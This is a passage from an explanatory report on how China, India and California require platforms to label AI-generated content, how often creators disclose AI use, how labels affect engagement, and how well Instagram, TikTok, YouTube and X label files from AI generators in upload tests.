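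India's rule demands much more than a disclosure button because platforms must verify what creators declare. YouTube asks creators about AI, but its general policy lets most of them remove an automatic label by changing their answer to "No". Unless YouTube treats Indian uploads differently or checks those answers in some other way, a regulator could reasonably ask how it has verified them. Meta's problem is that its disclosure rule exempts still images, while LexisNexis describes the Indian rules as covering both AI-generated images and videos.

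A platform that fails to meet these requirements risks losing its legal immunity. Indian law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post only if they exercise due diligence, which now includes the labelling duties. According to SCC Online, a platform falls short if it fails to act on AI content that breaks the rules, or knowingly allows or promotes it. One missed deepfake probably wouldn't be enough, since it is hard to argue that a platform knowingly allowed something its systems never detected.

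The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing unlawful content, including unlawful deepfakes that carry a label. Platforms now have three hours to remove such content after it is flagged, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. LexisNexis gives the new limits as two to three hours, down from 24 to 36, and notes that they apply whether or not the content was made with AI.

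Compliance with India's rule is hard to judge from outside. A viewer can see whether a post has a label, but not whether the platform asked the uploader about AI use, what the uploader answered or how the platform checked the answer. An audit would need the platforms' own records as well as test uploads.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act first applied to AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, it has required them to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, audio and video, and to offer a free tool that reads the marks. Some older guides give 1 January 2026 as the start date because they were written before it was postponed.

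A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extended the California AI Transparency Act to platforms, makers of cameras and phones, and websites that offer AI models for download. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), those websites may not distribute AI systems that do not comply with the Act. The duties start on 1 January 2027 for platforms and model-hosting sites and a year later for device makers, according to TechInformed.

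Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more amendments on 30 September 2026. AB 2713 rewrote the platform duty before it had started. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a large platform must:

- detect whether a record of origin is embedded in, attached to or otherwise associated with the content;
- show users clearly whether that record identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device, and name the AI system or device;
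- let users inspect the record on the platform, through a link or by downloading it;
- avoid knowingly stripping the record or its digital signature, as far as that is technically feasible.

According to CalMatters, SB 1000, the other amendment, defines a large platform as a public social media, file-sharing or mass messaging service, or a search engine, with more than two million unique monthly users in the past year. YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram easily qualify.

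The ban on stripping provenance records goes further than EU law, which only encourages platforms to keep them. YouTube could face a penalty if it still removes a Content Credential in January, as it did in the Post's 2025 test, provided it does so knowingly and could feasibly keep the credential.

Platforms may also have to redesign their labels. Meta's "AI info" label doesn't name the AI system in its title, and a notice that appears only in a post's description may not be clear enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of AB 853, reports that Meta was already using C2PA records to label AI content but didn't let users see the details. The committee's staff therefore thought displaying them would probably be feasible.

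California's duty is still much narrower than China's or India's. A platform doesn't have to ask uploaders about AI or run a detector, and it can ignore records that neither follow nor work with a widely adopted standard. Content Credentials meet that condition, but TikTok's private watermark probably doesn't. A watermark that leads to a stored Content Credential is harder to classify, because the Act includes records "otherwise associated with" the content. If the tornado video has lost every such record, California law doesn't require a label.

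SB 1000 should make the marks more informative. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that AI companies must now record whether their system created the content or only altered it, and that minor changes such as cropping and colour adjustment don't count. This could help platforms avoid repeating Meta's trouble with "Made with AI" labels on retouched photographs. SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so small generators must mark their output too.

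One of AB 2713's changes was meant to prevent piracy. AB 853 had let platforms meet the inspection duty by offering users a download of the content with its record attached, and copyright owners objected that this would make copying easier. Under the change, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in April 2026, users can download the record alone, in a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content. The format also makes it harder to pass off a fake as genuine by attaching a real photograph's record to it.

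The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. A platform that violated one requirement every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million (365 × $5,000), which is trivial for Google or Meta. The total would be far higher if a court counted every unlabelled post as a separate violation. The platform duty doesn't start until January, so nobody can have enforced it yet.

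#### Could a court or Congress block it?

Nobody appears to have challenged the AI Transparency Act in court so far, but challenges to other California laws show what one might look like. According to the Assembly committee's 2026 analysis, opponents have stopped the state from enforcing AB 2655, a 2024 law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes in the four months before a vote.

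Disclosure laws have had mixed results in court. A district court refused to suspend a law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). In a separate case over mental health warnings on social media, the trade group NetChoice argues that California can't force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

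Congress could also override state laws. In June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On an ordinary reading, that phrase wouldn't cover a rule about how YouTube displays a file's record, but it might cover the duty on AI companies to create the record.

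### The platform duties compared

| | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Must the platform ask uploaders about AI?** | Yes | Yes, and verify the answer | No |
| **Must it look for marks?** | Yes, in the metadata | It must use "appropriate" technical measures | Yes, if they follow a widely adopted standard |
| **What if the file has no mark?** | Label declared or suspected AI content | Label content found to be synthetic | No duty |
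| **Penalty** | Set by other laws | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

### Should platforms have this duty?

The best argument for a platform duty is that the platform handles every upload. It can check files from honest and dishonest uploaders, professionals and hobbyists, and it can check each file once on behalf of millions of viewers. In its 2025 analysis, the Assembly committee objected that California's original law left viewers to find and use a checking tool themselves, which few people would do for each video in a feed.

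Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms often didn't voluntarily label even files that carried recognisable signals of synthetic origin. A duty to read those signals and display the result could correct much of that failure without requiring platforms to guess whether a file is synthetic.

Industry groups argued in 2025 that the law was premature. TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that rigid rules could sideline the companies' own work on standards, and that a law aimed at large platforms would miss fringe sites. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) quotes the Consumer Technology Association's complaint that the bill came "before the tools for compliance are widely available". The point about fringe sites is still sound, but the complaint about timing is much weaker now that OpenAI and Google mark their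 output and the owners of the largest platforms help to run C2PA.

In the United States, a platform could also object that a mandatory label is compelled speech, meaning that the government is forcing it to publish a message. California's duty seems easier to defend against this objection than AB 2655, because a platform only has to pass on a factual record already associated with the file and doesn't have to decide whether a post is deceptive.

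But the record can be wrong. The Assembly committee described how someone could feed a real photograph into an AI generator and get it back unchanged except for a watermark. If the generator also attached a standard record, a California platform might have to label the real photograph as AI-made. A politician who wanted to dismiss the photograph as fake could then point to the label.

Duties to find unmarked AI content raise a bigger problem, because a platform has to act on uncertain evidence. If the law punishes missing labels more than wrong ones, a cautious platform will label too much. Suppose a missing label costs it M, a wrong label costs it F, and it puts the chance that a video is AI-made at p. Labelling is cheaper when:

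p > F / (F + M)

If a missing label does nine times as much harm as a wrong one, the platform should label anything with more than a 10% chance of being AI-made. About nine in ten labels on videos just above that threshold would be wrong.

India's rule seems the most likely to have this effect, because losing immunity could be extremely expensive. A wrongly labelled creator can complain, and Hogan Lovells reports that the amendment shortened the time for handling grievances, but one complaint does a platform little harm. The pressure is somewhat lower because a platform loses immunity only if it acted knowingly. The three-hour removal deadline adds to the pressure, since it leaves little time to investigate whether a flagged video is real.

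China's "suspected" label partly addresses the mislabelling of genuine footage because it indicates uncertainty, and the measures forbid harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling. However, viewers may pay little attention to the word "suspected", and someone whose genuine storm footage gets the label still has to persuade them that the storm happened.

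## Do creators disclose, and what does a label cost them?

YouTube, TikTok and Meta still rely on creators to say when they have used AI, and many creators don't. In field studies from 2025 and 2026, roughly half of AI-made posts carried a label. Among realistic fakes on subjects such as war and migration, only about a third did. A label seems to reduce the number of likes a post gets. There is little sign that platforms punish people who leave it off.

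### Three billion labels out of how many?

The number of AI items labelled on TikTok more than doubled between November 2025 and July 2026, to over 3 billion (C2PA, 2026). Creators may be disclosing more often, TikTok may have become better at recognising AI content, or people may be uploading more of it. C2PA doesn't give the total number of AI uploads, so the share that is labelled is unknown. Three billion labels would cover 75% of 4 billion uploads but only 25% of 12 billion. TikTok probably doesn't know the total either, because it would have to recognise every AI upload to count them, and it could then label them all.

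Estimates of AI's share of TikTok vary too much to fill the gap. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by the video-editing software company Kapwing, found that 59% of the videos served to a new account were "AI slop", or AI-generated junk. That figure covers the account's first 500 videos, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) found AI content in about 25% of top TikTok search results in June 2025. The two studies looked at different parts of TikTok at different times, so both figures could be right.

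### What researchers find in real posts

Researchers can instead collect real posts, work out which ones AI made, and count the labels. The result depends heavily on where they look.

For a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected 12,315 TikToks and YouTube Shorts in March 2025, all with at least one of 25 AI-related hashtags, such as #aiart. About 37% of the TikToks and 52% of the Shorts had an AI label. But a hashtag doesn't prove that AI made the video, and some of the TikToks were tutorials about AI tools. Kuipers therefore checked a sample of 616 videos, half with labels and half without, against each platform's own rules. A second coder checked 140 of them, and the two mostly agreed.

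Of the 154 unlabelled TikToks in the sample, 74 should have had a label, as should 29 of the 154 unlabelled Shorts. The thesis reports that 67% of the TikToks and 63% of the Shorts that needed a label had one, but those figures depend on the decision to make half the sample labelled. Weighting the results by how common labels were in the full dataset gives a better estimate for TikTok:

coverage = (0.369 × 151/154) / (0.369 × 151/154 + 0.631 × 74/154) ≈ 0.54

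In this calculation, 0.369 is the share of all the TikToks that were labelled, and 151 of the 154 labelled TikToks in the sample needed the label. The same calculation for Shorts gives about 65%. Both estimates are probably too high for AI content in general, because creators who tag a video #aigenerated aren't trying to hide that it was made with AI.

The TikTok estimate also depends on how one reads the rule. Kuipers counted clearly unrealistic AI videos as needing a label on TikTok, and these videos made up 85% of the 74 omissions. TikTok's guidelines require a label only for realistic scenes and people. On that reading, about 11 of the 154 unlabelled TikToks broke the rule.

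Stanusch and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics searched for 13 ordinary hashtags instead, including #health, #history and #trump, from Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged the top 30 results for each search without seeing the labels. On TikTok, 58% of the AI content from 16 June 2025 had no label or other disclosure. Ten days later the figure was 41%, so results from a sample of this size can vary a lot. On Instagram they found only 13 AI posts, three of which had a label.

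One clip in their results showed a nuclear-looking blast and came from a YouTube channel that specialises in AI explosions. The channel had followed the rules and disclosed that AI made the clip, but someone then posted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran, with no disclosure.

That August and September, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (*Agentic AI Accounts*, 2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI content, so they didn't have to judge every post by eye. About 55% of the posts had no disclosure. Only 10% of the creators always disclosed, 30% never did, and the rest sometimes did. Those who sometimes disclosed clearly knew how, so ignorance of the label can't explain their omissions. The sample may not be typical, because the researchers found the accounts through TikTok's recommendations, which steered them towards sexualised content.

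In the newest study, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 for words such as "war", "police" and "migrants". Their coders identified 43 deepfakes in a sample of the results, and 14 of these had a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true share with a label could plausibly be between 20% and 47%. Either the creator or the platform could have added the labels, so creators used the disclosure tool for at most a third of the deepfakes. Only one caption mentioned AI. All of the platforms except X require creators to disclose.

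Labels were much more common on the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with AI-related keywords. This supports the suspicion that Kuipers' hashtags picked out unusually open creators.

An increase in labels doesn't necessarily mean that creators are disclosing more often. Creators had applied 96% of the TikTok labels in Kuipers' data from March 2025, but only 37% of those that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in August 2026. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that TikTok's own systems now add most labels.

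### Marketers and advertisers

Thirty-four percent of Australian marketers who use generative AI for social media content say they label it, according to the trade publication B&T. The figure comes from a survey of more than 1,600 marketers worldwide by Capterra, a software-comparison site.

The survey is weak evidence about compliance. Social media content presumably includes captions and other text, which the platforms' AI rules don't require labels for, so some of the remaining 66% may have broken no rule. The survey also relied on answers about company practice, without a check of any posts, so other respondents may have exaggerated how often they label.

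About 76% of the Australian marketers also said that mandatory labels would improve their company's performance on social media, which is hard to reconcile with the first answer. Perhaps they think labels would help only if competitors had to use them too. B&T suggests that companies fear consumers' distrust and worry about a disadvantage if their rivals don't disclose, but it offers this as an explanation and doesn't attribute it to the marketers.

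Some advertisers may not know they have anything to disclose. Among Australian respondents whose companies outsource content, 85% worried about receiving AI-made work without realising it. A shop that hires a freelancer to make a product video could unknowingly publish an undisclosed AI advert.

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI-made adverts lack a disclosure. The closest evidence comes from the AI-only TikTok accounts, some of which promoted questionable health supplements, AI tools and online courses. Others featured a single invented character who resembled a human influencer, possibly to attract sponsors. More than half of all the accounts' posts lacked a disclosure, so some of the promotions probably did too, but Stanusch and colleagues give no separate figure. If creators publish these promotions as ordinary posts, they may also avoid the checks that TikTok applies to paid adverts.

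*Made with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of AI disclosures in Instagram adverts, found no difference between disclosures about the image and those about the text. It advised companies to limit their use of AI in social media adverts because that use would become more transparent. This is sensible advice for advertisers who expect to disclose, but those who don't expect anyone to notice their use of AI could choose not to disclose it.

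### Does a label cost views or likes?

YouTube's promise not to limit the audience or earnings of labelled videos covers its own decisions, but not how viewers react.

A first look at the Delft data suggests that labels do creators little harm. Kuipers's effect size for TikTok means that a randomly chosen labelled video had more views than a randomly chosen unlabelled one about 57% of the time. Labelled videos had slightly fewer likes per view on both platforms, but the differences were negligible by the usual convention.

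These correlations don't establish what effect a label has. Kuipers compared labelled videos with all the others, including some made without AI, so the difference in views could come from the use of AI rather than the label. Few YouTube viewers would have seen the labels anyway, because only 0.8% of the labelled Shorts displayed the label in the video player. The rest had it in the expanded description.

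In a June 2025 study, Stanusch and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between labelled and unlabelled AI content, and found no significant difference in engagement on TikTok. But they looked only at top search results, where a video that had lost its audience because of a label would be unlikely to appear. Their later study of AI-only accounts avoided that problem and also found no relevant correlation between labels and reach. However, creators in that study still chose which posts to label, and they may have chosen differently for videos they expected to do well.

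A study can isolate the effect of a label only if something other than the creator's choice determines which posts get one. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform introduced its disclosure rule. The study covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that the study found 7% to 8% fewer likes, and that some other studies found no change in engagement.

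A before-and-after comparison can't show on its own that labels reduced engagement, because people's attitudes to AI and the videos they posted may have changed at the same time. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments, in which disclosure again reduced engagement. This is the best evidence that labels reduce engagement, because the results of the controlled experiments agree with the data on real likes.

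The experiments also suggest why. People felt less connected to a creator who disclosed AI use, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort, and disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the loss. A notice explaining that someone spent a week writing and editing an AI-animated film might therefore hurt the creator less than a bare "AI-generated" label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) proposes a disclosure system that shows viewers what the creator contributed.

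*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) describes two online experiments with 325 and 371 people. Participants viewed Instagram profiles with pictures labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Both AI labels reduced engagement, most for emotional content, according to Sørensen's Copenhagen Business School article, *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. This evidence is weaker than the TikTok data because people in an online study may not behave as they do on their own feeds.

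#### The newsletter experiment

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), a Warwick working paper, found no such loss. The researchers showed 2,870 UK adults the same article from the news site The Conversation, with one of four randomly chosen versions of its picture. They then offered everyone the site's newsletter, and afterwards asked whether AI had made the picture.

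| Picture | Asked for the newsletter | Thought AI made the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, AI label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

The differences in sign-ups are small enough to be due to chance. But they don't contradict the TikTok result, because the experiment could rule out only average effects larger than 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. If a label had reduced sign-ups by 7% to 8%, as it did likes, the drop would have been less than three percentage points. The label also did little to change what people believed. Nearly half of those who saw it on the AI image still said the image wasn't AI-generated.

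People who thought AI had made the picture were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues' conclusion that "beliefs drive behavior" goes further than this comparison allows, because the study randomly assigned the pictures but not people's beliefs about them. Someone who already distrusted the news site might be more likely to suspect AI and less interested in its newsletter.

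The researchers tried to isolate the changes in belief that the random labelling caused. The estimated effect on sign-ups was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect on ratings of the site's quality was negative and statistically significant, so labels may damage a publisher's reputation even if the publisher doesn't immediately lose subscribers.

#### From likes to income

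None of these studies measured creators' income, and a 7% loss of likes may not mean a 7% loss of earnings. Many AI accounts receive no TikTok payments that a label could reduce. To earn money through TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, an account needs more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and each video must last at least a minute. Stanusch and colleagues reported that only 13% of the videos from the AI-only accounts qualified.

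Accounts that sell products or seek sponsors depend on reach instead. Their main risk is probably that fewer likes lead TikTok to recommend a video to fewer people. A label is likely to hurt a creator whose appeal is personal more than one who posts AI diagrams of the digestive system.

### What happens to creators who don't disclose?

YouTube penalizes only creators who consistently fail to disclose, so the most likely result of a single omission is that YouTube adds the label itself. Creators who don't disclose avoid the label if YouTube doesn't notice, so those who care only about engagement have no reason to disclose unless they risk a further penalty. TikTok's penalties for a single omission could give these creators a reason to disclose, but only if TikTok imposes them often enough.

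It is hard to establish how often platforms penalise creators for omitting a label. EU law requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions. Only Instagram's entries on synthetic media allowed a useful breakdown. Almost all of them (99.97%) recorded that a post was removed or shown to fewer people, but this figure doesn't show how often Instagram acted because a label was missing.

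Rijsbosch and colleagues also checked whether the 75 deepfakes in their sample were still online two to four weeks after they collected them. Four had disappeared, one from Instagram and three from TikTok. Two of the four had carried a label, so there was no obvious pattern of platforms removing posts for non-disclosure.

Stanusch and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that TikTok does nothing to make AI-only accounts label consistently, because outsiders can't see whether TikTok sent warnings or quietly reduced a post's reach. But 112 creators never disclosed, and some accounts stayed up for months while posting material that TikTok bans. If TikTok was punishing missing labels, it wasn't doing so firmly enough to change these creators' habits.

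The Next Web interprets YouTube's move to automatic labels in May 2026 as an acknowledgement that the honour system had failed. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues offers some support for this. They found a sharp increase in labels on YouTube videos uploaded from July. The increase would be expected if many creators had been ignoring the AI question, but a surge in AI uploads could also have caused it.

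### Confusion over what counts

Creators sometimes leave out a label without meaning to deceive. *Unspectacular Feed* found that what creators regard as using AI can conflict with what viewers expect them to disclose. Creators who post the same video on several platforms also face different rules, and sometimes have no proper way to follow them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identified 14 platforms with rules on disclosing AI content, but only eight of them, including YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, provided a labelling system for creators.

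Mixed content seems especially likely to go unlabelled. In their June 2025 study, Stanusch and colleagues found labels on 53% of the TikTok videos that consisted entirely of AI imagery, but on only 17% of those that combined it with ordinary footage. Someone who adds two generated shots to a real travel video may not think of the result as AI content, or may think nobody will spot the shots. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

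Confusion can also lead to unnecessary labels. In Kuipers' sample, 105 of the 154 labelled Shorts didn't need a label under YouTube's rules, nearly always because the video was clearly unrealistic. YouTube didn't show who had applied the labels. Creators may have misunderstood the rule or been cautious, but YouTube's systems may also have added some of them. One creator had labels on almost all of their Shorts and almost none of their TikToks.

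Even specialists struggle with borderline cases. Rijsbosch and colleagues refined their instructions over several rounds before coding their main sample, yet pairs of coders still disagreed about whether roughly one post in six was a deepfake under the EU definition. The platforms' rules are simpler, but they also require creators to decide what looks realistic and which changes matter, and some creators will get that wrong in good faith.

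## Do platforms label content from well-known AI tools?

Platforms should be able to easily label pictures straight from ChatGPT or Gemini, even if the poster discloses nothing, because the files usually carry a mark recording that AI made them. Journalists and researchers have tested this by posting such files without disclosing that they were AI-made and counting how many were labelled. In the largest test, in October 2025, five platforms labelled about a third of the posts. In a smaller test in September 2026, four platforms labelled 61% of the uploads.

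### The first tests, in October 2025

Indicator, a site that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. This is hard to excuse, since a company doesn't need anyone else's cooperation to recognise its own output.

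The Washington Post ran its test the same month. It confirmed that a Sora video carried a Content Credential, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. One clip can't establish how often a platform labels AI content, but if the system mostly worked, seven of the eight platforms would be unlikely to fail on a correctly marked file from one of the best-known generators.

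Only some of the seven platforms had promised to label AI video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would do so using Content Credentials. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with the standard.

All eight platforms also stripped the credential from the video, but YouTube still added its notice, so the stripping doesn't explain the missing labels.

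### March 2026: better, except on Instagram

For its second audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding Content Credentials more consistently.

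TikTok improved more than its score reflects. In October it labelled nothing from outside its own app, so it would have scored zero on files from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

IPTC published an analysis of the results by tool. Combined with a figure for Google's Veo that beSpacific's *YouTube stops hiding its AI labels* quotes from Indicator, it gives roughly this picture:

| | OpenAI | Google | Meta AI | All three |
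|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LinkedIn** | All | All | None | 67% |
| **Pinterest** | All | None | Labelled | 67% |
| **YouTube** | All | About half of Veo videos | None | About 50% |
| **TikTok** | Unclear | Unclear | None | About a third |
| **Instagram** | Apparently none | Apparently none | Some | 14% |

LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first place, but LinkedIn's only failures were on Meta's files and Pinterest's were on Google's. If Indicator used about the same number of files from each company, both platforms got their score by labeling the files of two companies out of three.

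Instagram labeled 15 of its 105 images. If a third of the 105, or 35, came from Meta's own generator, Meta AI, then Instagram missed at least 20 of those. A failure to read other companies' marks would therefore not fully explain the result.

### September 2026: ten tools on four platforms

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a test similar to Indicator's two audits of the platforms. Indicator had not published a third audit by late November. The researchers asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools couldn't produce both, which left 17 files. The researchers posted each file from an empty account with standard settings, using only the eight videos on YouTube, and checked for a label 24 hours later.

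| Tool | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini (Google)** | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| **Grok (xAI)** | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| **CapCut (ByteDance)** | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| **OpenAI** | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| **Adobe** | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| **HappyHorse** | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
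| **Meta AI** | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – |
| **Runway** | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – |
| **Luma** | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| **Kling** | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| **Total** | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 |

Instagram went from worst in March to best in September. It labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. Five files is a very small sample, but a platform that still labelled only one in seven would be extremely unlikely to label all five. Instagram also labelled six of the eight videos, whereas the Oversight Board's account mentioned no automatic labels for video.

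The platforms have also become better at recognising content made with tools from their own corporate groups. Instagram labelled the Meta AI image, TikTok labelled both CapCut files, X labelled both Grok files, and YouTube labelled the Gemini video. In October 2025, platforms had often failed to label such content, and in March YouTube was still missing half of the Veo videos.

YouTube seems to have got worse at labelling OpenAI's content. It labelled all of it in March, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video it received, as well as the Grok video. Both carried valid Content Credentials. Under its May 2026 policy, YouTube could have labelled them either by reading the credential or by using its new detection system. One file from each tool is too few to show whether YouTube regularly misses such videos.

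The 61% overall figure also somewhat overstates visible labelling. Seven of the 36 labels, six on Instagram and one on YouTube, seem to have appeared only in the post description. Without those seven, the platforms visibly labelled 29 of the 59 uploads, just under half.

### Why does a marked file go unlabelled?

A few tools still don't add a mark that platforms can read. In September, Luma's two files carried only a visible watermark. OpenAI appears to have closed one such gap. In 2025, the Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added no Content Credentials, but the OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made on the company's developer site a year later had valid ones.

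In March, Indicator reported that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to files from meta.ai, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, Meta AI's images did carry a plain metadata tag, which used the same vocabulary for AI content that OpenAI and Google put inside their Content Credentials. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently weren't checking for the plain tag.

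#### Companies that read different marks

Instagram had the opposite problem from LinkedIn. It seemed to check for the plain tag but not for Content Credentials, so it could recognise Meta's images but not OpenAI's or Google's. Pinterest checked for both but still missed Google's files because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest's software could interpret only OpenAI's simpler records.

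IPTC recommends that AI companies add both kinds of mark. IPTC maintains the plain tag and so has an interest in companies using it, but the advice is sensible because a second mark takes almost no extra work to add and gives each platform another chance to find one it can read. However, the plain tag has no signature, so anyone can delete it or add it to a real photograph.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* found nine platforms that say they look for metadata marks or Content Credentials. The study quotes Pinterest's claim that it has also built classifiers to detect AI content without "obvious markers". These classifiers should have caught Google's images when the mark reader failed, but the March results suggest that they mostly didn't.

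Some mismatches remained in September. TikTok labelled everything from Gemini and Grok but missed both OpenAI files and the Runway image, although all of these carried valid Content Credentials. The OpenAI and Runway images also had Google's SynthID watermark, but this second mark didn't help. TikTok can clearly read some credentials, so the most obvious explanation for the misses is that companies write their credentials differently.

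HappyHorse and Kling use another mark, a metadata tag called "AIGC", which appears to be the format that China's labelling rules require. TikTok labelled the videos from both tools, but not Kling's image. YouTube labelled HappyHorse's video but not Kling's, and X labelled none of the three files. A company can therefore mark its output to comply with one country's law, yet viewers on foreign platforms may still see no label.

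#### Phones and laptops

Indicator found that the device used for uploading also affected whether a file got a label. The most likely reason is that some devices change the file before the platform receives it.

When someone downloads an AI image to a laptop and uploads it through a web browser, the browser usually sends the file unchanged, with its metadata intact. On a phone, the image may first go through the photo library, and the platform's app may convert it to another format or compress it to save data. If any of these programs writes a new file without copying the metadata, the platform receives an unmarked image, and even a good mark reader will find nothing. This could also explain why Instagram missed some Meta AI images in March while recognising others with the same tag.

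If this explanation is right, platforms can fix much of the problem themselves, because they make the apps. Before compressing a picture on the phone, the app could read the picture's mark and then send the result with the picture. An invisible watermark would also help if the platform can read it.

#### Marks that platforms read and don't show

A platform can also read a mark correctly and show viewers nothing. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and helps drive C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data, but that it is "sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". Parsons has good reason to present the standard favourably, so his admission is probably true. Nobody outside a platform can tell how many missing labels this practice explains, because a post looks the same whether the platform read the mark and showed no label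 or never found the mark.

A platform that can't interpret Google's credentials needs better software, but one that already knows a video is AI-generated only has to display a notice. Starting in January 2027, California will require platforms to show users a file's record of origin. This should affect the second kind of platform soonest.

#### Reposts

Removing a file's mark after upload causes harm when someone reposts the file elsewhere. The EU's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay with content when people share it again.

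Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their September posts where they could and found that only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file, in the metadata and as a Content Credential. YouTube's downloads sometimes contained C2PA signals. So if TikTok labels a Gemini video and someone reposts it on Instagram, Instagram has TikTok's mark to read even if TikTok has removed Google's. This doesn't help with the OpenAI video, which TikTok never labelled.

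### What the companies say

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record about Indicator's first audit but didn't dispute its findings. On background, they described AI labelling as a work in progress that would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't respond. When the Post asked about its Sora test, Google's spokesperson Christa Muldoon said that Content Credentials were one part of the company's strategy and that "adoption will take time". Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X didn't reply, and LinkedIn and Pinterest wouldn't comment on the record.

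YouTube moved to more prominent labels and automatic detection two months after the second audit. It said it was responding to creators and viewers who value transparency, and didn't mention the tests. Indicator, quoted by beSpacific, said the change brought YouTube roughly into line with TikTok but that "implementation is key". The two unlabelled videos in September suggest this caution was justified.

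X labelled the smallest share of uploads in September. In November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that the company was testing an automated way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-generated.

Critics disagree with the companies about how hard the problem is. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, was more open to the possibility that technical obstacles are real. She told Indicator that companies should specify them so that others could help, instead of using complexity "as a shield for inaction".

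Quinn is probably right about much of it. In March, LinkedIn could read the more complicated mark but not the plain tag, and a company that size can surely read a line of photo metadata. Instagram's recovery in six months suggests that the earlier failures were technically avoidable. But no platform can decide alone which version of a standard every AI company should use, and "tomorrow" is too soon given the work of keeping up with ten generators that each change how they mark files.

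### How much can upload tests show?

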